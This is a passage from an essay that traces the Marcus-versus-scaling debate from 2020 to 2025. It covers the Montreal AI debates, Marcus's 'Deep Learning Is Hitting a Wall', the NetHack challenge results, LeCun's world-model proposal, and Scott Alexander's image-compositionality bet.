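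In his advice on prompts, Gwern also noted that users had found GPT-3 would fail a math problem when it had to answer at once but solve it when the prompt set up a dialogue that worked through the steps. He explained that the network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps gives it more. Reasoning models, which arrived four years later, learn during training to write out such steps.

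### The hybrid alternative

Three months before GPT-3, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus had proposed an alternative with four steps: a hybrid design, a large stock of general knowledge, ways to reason with that knowledge even when it is incomplete or uncertain, and cognitive models. He put the models last because he thought a system could not build them without the other three. In the grape juice story, such a system would record what was in the glass, look up that both juices are harmless drinks, infer that the mixture is too, and predict that the drinker would be fine. If it gave a bad answer, its designers could also see where it had gone wrong, which nobody could do with GPT-3. But Marcus had no such system to run on the same 157 tests. GPT-3 could at least attempt them all, and its successors kept improving.

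In December 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb proposed a different kind of hybrid in *Neurosymbolic AI*, one that works as a cycle. A network learns from data, researchers extract rules from it in a logical language, and a reasoning program works with those rules. People can then check or correct the rules and put them back into the network as constraints on further training. This approach relies less on knowledge that people write in advance. Its weak point is the extraction, because a short list of rules may describe a large network badly.

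Marcus defended the hybrid approach on March 26, 2020, in an online debate with Danny Lange of Unity. He said that at least deep learning and classical AI would be needed, and that the answer might include ideas nobody had thought of yet. He admitted that classical AI usually covers too little, because people have to write so much of it by hand. When he pointed out that almost all the world's software is built on symbols, Lange replied that this was because programming languages are designed for people.

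According to MIT Technology Review, Lange thought deep learning had not yet had enough data or computing power to show what it could do. Marcus had given the example of a network that mistook a foam-covered baseball for an espresso. Lange blamed such errors on weak models trained on only 10 or 20 million images, and suggested using simulations to produce far more varied images. Marcus answered that there would always be some case nobody had thought of. More data has since made image recognition much better, as Lange expected, but such errors still occur.

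### The second Montreal event

Marcus returned to Montreal.AI on December 23, 2020, this time to moderate an online event with 16 speakers on three panels. The panels covered the design of AI systems, lessons from neuroscience and psychology, and trust. Synced quotes him asking how researchers could "take AI to the next level".

Sutton used his time on the first panel to say that AI had very little computational theory, rather than to defend "The Bitter Lesson". He took the idea from the neuroscientist David Marr, who wanted any account of an information-processing system to begin with such a theory, which states the system's goal and the reason for it. According to VentureBeat, Sutton complained that the argument between neural networks and symbols was about "how you achieve something", as if everyone already agreed on what they were trying to do.

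His own candidate was reinforcement learning, which he called the first computational theory of intelligence. In this theory, an agent tries to get as much reward as possible. It needs a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how much reward to expect, and a model of how the world behaves. He allowed that other theories might be worth exploring.

Sutton's proposal does not settle the dispute over symbols, because either a neural network or a symbolic program could supply the policy. It also does little to support GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, not to get rewards from the world. Sutton had written the scaling camp's favorite essay, "The Bitter Lesson", but his proposal described a rather different route to intelligence.

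Other speakers on the panel more openly opposed relying on data alone. Pearl said that knowledge does not emerge from data, and that people use structures they are born with to question the world. He added that even if a system learned such structure from data, it would still need to represent it in a form it could communicate to people. Lamb argued for combining logic with machine learning so that people could understand and trust the results.

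Yejin Choi, a professor at the University of Washington who studies common sense in AI, said that nobody would reach common sense just by "making the tallest building in the world taller", and that GPT-4, -5 or -6 might not be enough. She suggested several lines of research, including combining neural and symbolic representations. By late 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6, and the best models easily handled the everyday situations that Marcus and Davis had used as tests. These models were the product of much more than scale, since their developers had also trained them with human feedback and with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

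## "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" and the replies of 2022

On March 10, 2022, Marcus brought his case against scaling to a much larger audience with an essay in Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Thousands of people mocked it on Twitter. In his review of the essay, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he suspected that few of them had read past the title. In the text, which is more cautious than the title, Marcus wrote that scaling may already have begun to run into limits and that deep learning would turn out to be a small part of what trustworthy AI needs.

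### Errors, facts and scaling laws

Marcus thought deep learning worked best where mistakes do little harm. His iPhone had found an old photo of a rabbit that he had never labeled, and he didn't much mind that it sometimes confused baby photos of his two children. He worried more about cars. A Tesla driving itself had failed to recognize either a person in the middle of the road or the stop sign they were holding, so the driver had to take over.

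He also complained that language models got facts wrong. A chatbot built on GPT-3 had claimed that Bill Gates invented COVID-19. OpenAI tried to fix such problems, but the resulting system explained how eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation. This criticism has held up better than the rest of the essay. Models in 2026 make errors this silly much less often, but they still invent facts, and users often can't tell which ones without checking.

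Compositionality gets only a few words in the essay, though Marcus later listed it among the main claims. Better examples came within weeks from programs that draw pictures from descriptions. TechLife's *Gary Marcus Publicly Yells That Hinton And Musk* summarizes an article he wrote in June for Scientific American. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 confused a red cube on top of a blue cube with a blue cube on top of a red one, and Google's Imagen had similar trouble with an astronaut and a horse. These are pictorial versions of Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentences about John and the girl. The blogger Scott Alexander soon bet that image generators would learn to get such pairs right, and in 2026 they usually do.

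Marcus's main target was the scaling laws. He objected that they measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He also pointed out that they are only observed trends, like Moore's law for computer chips, which held for decades and then arguably began to slow. He thought the slowing had already started in language models. DeepMind had found that its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher gained less from its size in logic and mathematics than in reading comprehension. Google had found that enlarging its chatbot LaMDA improved its fluency much more than its accuracy. Google's remedy was to let LaMDA consult a search system and a calculator, which suited Marcus's argument.

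Less than three weeks after the essay, other results from DeepMind suggested a different explanation for some of the slowing. The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text, which took about 5 × 10²³ operations. It used a similar amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test, and scored 67.5% on a large collection of exam questions, against 60% for Gopher. So part of what looked like a limit of scaling came from training large models on too little text. The result also supports Marcus's warning about scaling "laws", because OpenAI's original ones had recommended using most of any extra computing power to train larger models.

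His best evidence about how language models produce their answers was a study of arithmetic by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues. They compared how often numbers appeared in a model's training text with its accuracy on problems that used those numbers. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. A rule for multiplication works equally well for rare numbers, so the model had not learned such a rule.

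### The case for hybrids

Marcus gave four reasons for combining networks with symbols. First, most human knowledge, from recipes to history, already exists in symbolic form, and he thought it foolhardy to relearn it all from scratch. Second, deep learning struggled with arithmetic. Third, symbolic programs were better at querying databases and following long chains of reasoning, and engineers could sometimes prove these programs correct, as microprocessor designers do. Fourth, nobody could see why a network gave a particular answer.

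The first reason is a weak argument against language models, because they learn from those same recipes and histories. The third has held up well, since developers now routinely connect their models to databases and other programs.

He also used spelling as an example. Older spell checkers had rules about how people make mistakes, such as doubling a letter or swapping two neighbors. Peter Norvig of Google pointed out that with enough data, a spell checker can look at how users correct themselves. If many people type "teh book" and then "the book", no rule is necessary. Marcus wanted both methods. He quoted Davis's observation that Google corrected "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", although hardly anyone could have typed it before. That doesn't show that a rule was at work, because Google had announced in October 2020 that it was using a deep network for spelling.

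### Hinton and the radiologists

The essay opens with a forecast Hinton made at a 2016 conference in Toronto. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. He said people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus replied in 2022 that not one radiologist had lost a job to deep learning, and in his 2024 review he marked that claim "Still true".

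Hinton had combined two forecasts, one about reading images and one about the profession, and the first was more accurate. By 2026, AI could read some kinds of scan, such as mammograms, about as well as specialists, and many hospitals used it. But radiologists also choose which scans to take, combine the results with a patient's history and talk to other doctors. Hospitals still employed radiologists and trained new ones in 2026, and following Hinton's advice would have caused a serious shortage. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

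This was a fair example of hype, but it has little bearing on whether deep learning needs symbols. Marcus himself noted that radiology systems worked almost entirely from images and ignored the written record. An AI system can overcome that lack of information and breadth without explicit rules.

### A symbolic program wins at NetHack

The essay's other main example, NetHack, bears more directly on the dispute. It is a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and looks for an amulet. The screen consists of text characters, so vision is hardly a problem. But the dungeon is new in every game, a winning game can take more than 100,000 moves, and death is permanent.

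In 2021 researchers at Facebook and elsewhere organized a dungeon game contest with separate prizes for neural and symbolic entries. Marcus reported that a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1. He suspected that it won because the dungeon changes, so players cannot memorize the board and have to reason about objects and their relations.

The organizers' account, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), supports the score. It reports that symbolic programs took the top three places and that the winner's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry. But that neural entry was a hybrid. Its designers had trained a network to fight monsters and written rules for everything else, including when to fight. The entry most like the systems Marcus recommends therefore lost to one that used no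 learning.

The winning program, AutoAscend, kept a record of the map, the monsters and the player's inventory, and chose among strategies that could interrupt one another. If it met a monster while exploring, it switched to combat, scored each of 34 possible actions and took the one with the best score. Its rules for hunger were to eat safe, fresh corpses first, then packed rations, and to pray when fainting, but at most once every 500 turns.

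Hambro and colleagues attribute the result largely to knowledge of this kind. Programmers could easily write down a strategy such as finding the town in the mines, but a network trained by reinforcement learning had to discover it by pressing keys, with rewards that came rarely and long after the moves that earned them. Nobody knew a good way to give the network the advice on the game's fan-written wiki. This is evidence for built-in knowledge, but only indirect evidence for operations over variables. No entry came close to winning the game. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, while human players who win score about 7 million on average.

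In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus trained networks on a large set of games they generated with AutoAscend. Their best network scored more than twice as much as earlier networks trained on recorded games, but larger networks and more data did not close the gap to AutoAscend.

Language models start with an advantage in NetHack because their training text includes discussions of it. A common measure of their progress is the share of human games reaching the same depth and experience level that end in a win. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 1.78% on this measure when it chose individual keystrokes and 4.64% when it could call ready-made skills written as code. Using the skills also cut the cost per game to about an eighth. Even with them, its average game score was only about 1,300, well below AutoAscend's median, although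 the conditions were not the same.

Newer models do much better. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best game on the public leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6%. The paper's own agent, which writes programs to search a complete log of everything that has happened to it, reached 25.7% in a single game and 40.8% in a series of five games in which it kept the log. None of these games ended in a win, so NetHack remains unsolved in 2026. Marcus can point out that the best agents work by writing and running code, but nobody had to write their strategies for them, as people did for the symbolic program that won in 2021.

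### Mockery, and a challenge with a date

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the occasion to mock the essay. In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, Marcus recalls Altman's phrase "mediocre deep learning skeptic". Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, posted a picture that DALL-E 2 had made from the essay's title. Marcus noted in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* that the program had garbled the words. LeCun joined in on Facebook in May.

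That month DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, a research director there, wrote on Twitter that the game was over and that everything now depended on scale, though his list of remaining work also included better memory, more kinds of input and new sources of data. He added that large networks had no difficulty creating and manipulating symbols, so nobody needed philosophy about symbols. The tweet prompted Marcus to start his blog. In his Scientific American article he noted that Gato gave three captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher, two of which mentioned players who were not in the picture. De Freitas was right that large networks would learn to use symbols, but their later improvement in reasoning also depended on new training methods.

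Hinton proposed a test in *Geoff Hinton on revolutionizing artificial intelligence... again*, an episode of roboticist Pieter Abbeel's *The Robot Brains Podcast* released on June 1, 2022. TechLife reports that he said anyone who believed in the wall should list the things deep learning could not do. He expected to show in five years that it had done them. Marcus replied in an open letter that he and Davis had just written such a list for a bet he had offered to Elon Musk.

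Hinton's five-year challenge ends in June 2027. It is much better than an exchange of insults because it has a deadline, and a list can be checked. But it tests ability, and Marcus's main claim was about mechanism, so Hinton could win without settling the dispute.

### Can a network learn to manipulate symbols?

LeCun gave a fuller answer on June 16 in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, written for the magazine Noema with Jacob Browning, a philosopher at New York University. They accepted that symbolic reasoning is important and that networks did it unreliably. Such reasoning demands precision, since (3 − 2) − 1 is 0 but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. In an example of their own, DALL-E was asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, and it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel.

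Browning and LeCun thought the real question was whether designers have to build in the ability to manipulate symbols or a system can learn it. Children learn to multiply on paper by following steps, such as starting with the rightmost column and carrying. A network could likewise learn from many examples of people using symbols. Browning and LeCun suggested that humans acquired symbols in a similar way, as an invention for cooperating, like maps and rituals. On this view, the inner voice people reason with comes from speaking and calculating aloud.

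They had a technical objection to the usual kind of hybrid as well. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. If a network passes its output to a module that picks one symbol or another, most small changes make no difference and a few flip the answer, so the error gives the network hardly any guidance about how to improve. They also feared that forcing all reasoning through such a module would create a bottleneck.

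Finally, Browning and LeCun argued from history. Critics in the 1960s had pointed out that simple networks could not learn certain functions, and backpropagation later solved this. The next problems were unstable training, too little data and then the need for human labels, and researchers had got past each of them. Browning and LeCun expected symbolic reasoning to be another such hurdle, but they said they did not think scaling up would be enough.

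Marcus answered in Noema that August. He said that a system that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid, or in his words, "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". As in his 2001 book, he treated whether a system manipulates symbols as a separate question from how it came to do so. He also denied believing that a system that starts without symbol manipulation could never acquire it. In the book he had called such acquisition unlikely but had not ruled it out. He described his earlier position accurately, though his essay's talk of a wall made it easy to misread.

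As in 2018, his positive argument was that "Something has to be innate." He sorted systems into three groups:

- systems with symbol manipulation built in, such as programming languages
- systems without it that are able to acquire it from suitable training
- systems that cannot fully acquire it, whatever their training

Marcus placed the networks of 2022 in the last group, with some caveats. Part of his evidence was that they kept failing. Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, scored about 50% on difficult high school problems but still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. He also pointed to infants, who pick up abstract patterns long before anyone teaches them arithmetic, and to bees, which can work out where the sun will be in conditions they have never experienced. Browning and LeCun had not discussed either example.

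He was least convincing on history. He called their argument a weak induction, like expecting share prices to keep rising because they have risen so far. His logical objection was fair, but their forecast was good. Within a few years, reasoning models were solving much harder problems than those Minerva had failed to solve.

Marcus also said that Browning and LeCun had made a "monumental concession" by writing that everyone in deep learning considered symbol manipulation necessary for human-like AI. He quoted Manning, who sensed "some evolution" in LeCun's position. Browning and LeCun's claim about everyone in deep learning was hard to reconcile with Hinton's talk comparing symbols to the aether. But they also said that deep learning was aiming for the right symbol-using behavior, not for symbols inside the machine. They had conceded that an AI system needs to be able to manipulate symbols,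 which Marcus read as a concession about how the system has to work.

### Evidence that could separate them

Marcus's grouping can at least be tested by training a network with no special machinery for variables and seeing whether it acquires some. Li and Webb's multilayer perceptrons did so in 2026, given varied enough data, so Marcus had put ordinary networks in the wrong group for simple patterns. The result does not refute his view that something must be innate. No experiment could refute that view in its weakest form, because every network starts with a design and a training rule.

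A harder test is whether the learned procedure stays exact on longer inputs. Marcus cited a 2022 DeepMind study, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, which trained thousands of networks on tasks such as reversing a string of characters and tested them on much longer strings. LSTMs and transformers did badly at reversal, but networks succeeded when they had an added stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first one out. This is good evidence that built-in structure matters. It does not contradict Browning and LeCun, who had objected only to modules that gradient descent cannot train, because the stack was differentiable and gradient descent could train the whole system.

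The two sides' predictions differed most on how much experience learning requires. Marcus expected a little built-in symbolic machinery to make learning much more efficient. One test would be to train two networks, one with such machinery and one without, on only as much data as a child gets. Comparing networks fairly with actual children is hard. The infants in Marcus's study needed far fewer examples than Li and Webb's networks, but they had already been listening to people for seven months. Newborns are a better test. In 2008, Judit Gervain and colleagues found that newborns' brains respond differently to ABB patterns than to sequences with no repetition. They found no such difference for ABA patterns, so newborns may only be noticing immediate repetition, a simpler ability than learning a rule over variables.

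Researchers can also use meta-learning to train a network to learn quickly. The network first practices on many small tasks, which gives it starting weights that suit new tasks of the same kind. *Whither Symbols?* (2025) compares how a meta-learned network and an ordinary one learn formal languages, which are simple artificial languages defined by rules, from between one and 10,000 examples. The meta-learned network needs far fewer examples. It has this advantage before it sees any examples of a new language, so the advantage is innate relative to that language, even though the network acquired it by gradient descent. Evolution might have given infants a head start in a comparable way. If so, whether the head start is built-in or learned depends on whether one starts from birth or from the evolution before it. Marcus and LeCun could then have agreed on all the facts and still disagreed about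 which it was.

### LeCun's plan for new architectures

On June 27, eleven days after the Noema essay, LeCun posted *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a long paper with no experiments that set out what he wanted to build. He described six modules: one for perception, a world model that predicts what will happen next, a cost module that scores how bad a situation is, an actor that proposes actions, a short-term memory, and a configurator that sets up the others for the current task.

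For quick reactions, perception leads straight to action. For deliberate ones, which LeCun compared to Kahneman's System 2, the system plans. Starting from its current state s₀, it imagines taking actions a₀, a₁ and so on, using the world model to predict each new state:

s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t)).

It then looks for the actions that minimize the total cost C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T). If the world model and the cost are smooth functions, the system can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total, and use that to improve the plan step by step. Networks are trained with the same calculus, but here it adjusts the actions instead of the weights. LeCun had said in New York that nobody knew how to make reasoning compatible with gradient descent, and this was his proposal for doing so.

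He also had a new answer to the problem of blurry video. The world model would not predict pixels. One network encodes the present, x, another encodes what comes next, y, and training reduces

distance(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), z)),

where z stands for whatever x does not determine. The encoders can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, and keep what matters. Bengio had made much the same point with his pile of blocks. The danger is that both encoders learn to output the same thing for every input, which makes the distance zero and the prediction useless, so training also has to reward them for keeping information.

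Marcus found the plan remarkably similar to his own 2020 paper. Both men wanted common sense, reasoning and richer models of the world, and neither thought that scaling or reinforcement learning would be enough. He pointed out that LeCun had built in all six modules and permanently fixed part of the cost module, which measures the system's "discomfort". He asked why LeCun accepted that much innate structure but not symbols. In an interview with ZDNET that September, Marcus said researchers had explored only "one little tiny corner" of possible AI designs.

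LeCun's and Marcus's goals did overlap. But LeCun had been arguing for networks that predict the world since before their 2018 exchange, and his design drew little from Marcus, who had recommended a large store of explicit knowledge and tools for reasoning with it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber complained more specifically that LeCun had failed to credit work on world models that he and others had been publishing since 1990.

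LeCun still disagreed with both camps. He told VentureBeat in 2022 that there were "no walls being hit" and that progress was, if anything, speeding up, but he also rejected the idea that it was "just a matter of making those models bigger". He has since left Meta but kept to his plan. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) introduces him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. The leading models of 2026 do not use his design, so it is still unproven.

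### The third Montreal event

Marcus and Boucher held their third event online on December 23, 2022. The announcement, *AI Debate 3*, called it the debate "the AI world is waiting for" and listed Marcus as moderator. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier, and millions of people were trying a large language model for the first time. The slides Marcus later adapted from his talk, *A very very brief history of AI so far*, start with Marvin Minsky's overoptimistic 1967 prediction that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

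Like the second event, it was more a series of short talks than a debate. Choi returned, d'Avila Garcez spoke for hybrid systems, and Schmidhuber spoke for neural networks. The best-known speaker was the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose work had inspired much of the nativist side in psychology. He granted that language models might be useful but thought they revealed nothing about human language, because they would learn languages impossible for children as readily as real ones.

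In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested that claim by training small GPT-2-type models on altered versions of English. Some versions had shuffled words, and others had grammatical rules that depended on counting words. The models learned these versions less well than ordinary English, although they had no built-in grammar.

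## Bets that models would keep making the same mistakes

Some arguments in 2022 were about single prompts. A critic would publish a prompt a model had failed, a newer model would get it right a year later, and the two sides would disagree about what that proved. The main opponents were Marcus and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog. Alexander also made a three-year bet with one of his readers about five prompts for pictures.

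### "A horse riding an astronaut"

When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it did not give Marcus access, but Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, shared his access with him. For *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), Marcus, Davis and Aaronson gave the program 14 captions and had it draw ten pictures for each. Five captions produced at least one completely correct picture, but none produced ten.

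The captions were chosen because they were expected to cause trouble. DALL-E 2 usually drew the right things but arranged them wrongly. One caption described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every picture contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and a creature with many legs, but none got more than one of the relations right. When the caption described an old man talking to his parents, the program never drew two people older than the man. It also had trouble with the word "no". Half of its oil paintings of a couple caught in the rain with no umbrellas included an umbrella.

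Marcus and colleagues pointed out that how to score such results depends on what the system is used for. An artist who can choose among ten pictures needs only one good one, but a system that people trust with their safety has to be right nearly every time. That October, *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) extended the tests to eight features of grammar, including passives, word order and negation.

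Part of the trouble probably came from CLIP, the network DALL-E 2 used to process captions. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match captions with pictures, which it could usually do just by identifying the things a caption mentions. Few photo collections contain both a red cube on a blue cube and a blue cube on a red one. Tristan Thrush, Candace Ross and colleagues had just built a test of this weakness, called Winoground, in which captions with the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", must be matched to the right pictures. People got about 90% right, while none of the models, including CLIP, did much better than chance.

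In May, Google announced its own image generator, Imagen, and credited it with a "deep level of language understanding". Marcus pointed out in *Horse rides astronaut* that Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse very well but failed in all four published attempts at a horse riding an astronaut. Several researchers defended Imagen on Twitter. One suggested that it had enough common sense to reject the request, and others blamed its training pictures. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, got the right picture by asking for a horse riding on an astronaut's shoulders.

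Marcus reasonably inferred from this that the problem was how Imagen processed the sentence, since it could draw the scene. He added that its success with the usual version, in which the astronaut rides the horse, might come from something more like keyword matching than grammar. Imagen had no step that parsed a sentence's grammatical structure, and he called it wishful thinking to expect full sensitivity to grammar without one. He warned that he might be wrong, because Google had not let him try Imagen and he was relying on examples other people had posted.

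### Rerunning the old failures

Alexander had run into the same problem when he tried to design stained glass windows with DALL-E 2. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of it, perhaps after a few months of research. Some of his readers thought this was naive, and he gave his reasons for the guess in *My Bet* in June 2022.

Alexander took nine prompts on which Marcus had shown GPT-2 failing and tried them on the newest version of GPT-3. For a prompt about adding one trophy to two on a table, GPT-2 had given a total of five, and the new model gave three. GPT-2 had continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole", and the new model wrote "Greek". By his count, the new model got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly one graded. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, including the stories about the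 grape juice and the dry cleaner's, and gave the new version four and a half points. The half point was for a story about a lawyer with stained pants, in which the lawyer still wore a bathing suit to court but now had excuses to give the judge. Alexander also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had fixed Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign of it.

Some of the remaining mistakes were arguably reasonable answers. The new model wrote that someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, where Marcus expected English. Americans rarely say that they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a plausible way to continue the sentence. When Alexander asked for the person's most likely first language, the model wrote "English".

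He concluded that newer models usually fix such failures within a year or two without any change in the basic method, so the failures are weak evidence of the method's limits. He cautioned that fixing a particular mistake doesn't prove a model has anything like human intelligence, since a new version of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could do that too.

The next day, Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that the models were improving but saw "zero qualitative change". He had always cared about kinds of failure, such as losing track of objects or misjudging physical events, not whether a model failed on one exact string of words, and he thought each kind was as easy to find as before. People had recently discovered that GPT-3 did better on some problems if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Davis produced a new failure by using the phrase in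 a question about when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months, with the explanation that a new cow takes that long to be born.

Davis also objected that Alexander had retested only the failures. If a model that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin were retested on only the questions it got wrong, it would get about half of them right without having improved. A fair comparison has to repeat the old successes too. When Davis reran the full set of questions from the MIT Technology Review article, the newer version gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some old ones, but it also got some questions wrong that the original had got right. The overall improvement was smaller than Alexander's six prompts had suggested. The objection is weaker for the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3, since Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better.

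### What would count as understanding

Marcus ended his reply by offering to bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same result, so the bet would not have tested anything they disagreed about.

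Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what the failures meant. Marcus thought the models lacked cognitive models of the world and that more text would not supply them. Alexander suspected that brains and networks both start by matching shallow patterns and move on to deeper ones as they get bigger and learn more, and that reasoning about the world is among the deepest of these rather than a separate ability. By an estimate he called irresponsible, the brain is about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and a hundred thousand times the size of GPT-2. He did not see how the failures of two models so much smaller than the brain could rule out success at its size, though he put his confidence in the theory at close to 50%.

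He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old girl, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Nobody would say that the girl was missing some part of a mind, so a mixed score does not show that a model is missing one either. This is a fair point about what test scores can prove, but one child is a very small sample. Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that human weakness is the wrong standard, since people are bad at arithmetic and nobody would call a machine intelligent for being bad at it too.

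Alexander attached probabilities to several forecasts, including a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning and could, for example, beat a ten-year-old. As of late 2026, this looks likely to come true early, though people can still argue about what counts as "embarrassing". Marcus found the forecast too vague to bet on, because a hybrid in which deep learning was one part of a dozen would also satisfy it. Their probabilities differed most on whether AI would need symbols. Marcus put the probability at 80% and interpreted Alexander's as 34%.

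Aaronson then asked Marcus for a task that even a hypothetical GPT-10 would do badly if nobody added any new ideas. Marcus repeated an answer he had given in May. He would post a video admitting he was wrong if a model built just like GPT-3, but bigger, could read whole novels and watch whole movies, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. Models in 2026 can take in a novel or a long video and discuss the characters' motives. But their developers did much more than make GPT-3 bigger, so these models don't meet Marcus's condition. His promise could not settle much because nobody built the system he described.

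### The bet with Vitor

One of the readers who thought Alexander naive was a commenter called Vitor, who wrote that truly solving DALL-E 2's problem "seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence. In June 2022 the two of them bet $100. On June 1, 2025, they would take the best image generator they could get access to, which Alexander could choose, and give it prompts for five pictures:

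- in stained glass, a woman in a library and, on her shoulder, a raven with a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The program would draw ten pictures for each prompt. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the ten was correct in every detail, and Alexander needed successes on three of the five prompts. If the two bettors disagreed, Gwern would decide.

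Most of the prompts call for something in an unusual place, so a program that can only identify which things belong in the picture will tend to put that thing somewhere more ordinary. For example, DALL-E 2 often put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox.

The rule made the bet easier for Alexander to win. If a program draws a scene correctly only one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Its chance of passing three or more of the five prompts is then about 77%. So a program could probably win the bet while getting nine pictures out of ten wrong. An artist could tolerate that error rate, but it would fall far short of the reliability Marcus wanted.

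In September 2022, a reader who worked at Google got permission to run the prompts on Imagen, substituting robots for people because Imagen would not generate people. Alexander claimed an early win in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, counting the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes. His readers disagreed, and Surge AI, a company that collects human judgments of AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The raters split evenly on the llama, partly because the bell looked like a globe. None of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and let the bet continue.

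Before the withdrawal, Marcus (2022) compared the affair to Clever Hans in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* Hans was a horse famous around 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic, but he was watching his trainer's face and stopped tapping his foot when the trainer tensed up. Marcus complained that Alexander had used five homemade prompts when he could have asked for results on Winoground, had allowed ten tries at each, and had tested several programs and reported a win for the best one. He compared three successes out of five to tossing a coin five times. That comparison is weak because a program will hardly ever put a top hat on the cat in a factory by luck, while a coin comes up heads half the time. His other complaints were sound. Alexander replied that Google had not tricked him, since he had gone around begging someone to run the prompts. He conceded that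 Marcus was right to urge caution about five examples, but still considered them "some evidence" that ordinary progress was enough.

The following table gives the results over the three years. Surge AI's raters judged the second and third sets of pictures, and Alexander judged the others.

| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, Sept. 2022 | DALL-E 3, Jan. 2024 | Imagen 3, Dec. 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
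|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat in top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bell on llama's tail | No | Tied | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fox with lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Farmer with red basketball | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Progress was slower than many people expected. In *My Bet*, Alexander had predicted that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it could solve all of these problems. When Surge AI tested DALL-E 3, it solved two of the five, and a rival program, Midjourney, solved none. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had a community forecast of 90%, but the answer was no.

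In December 2024, the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* argued that Google's newest image generator had won the bet for Alexander. He counted three successes, exactly the number he needed, but he could not reach Edwin Chen, Surge AI's founder, for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's image generator, GPT-4o, got all five images right. Alexander announced the result on July 8 in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Gwern agreed that he had clearly won, and was willing to count the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

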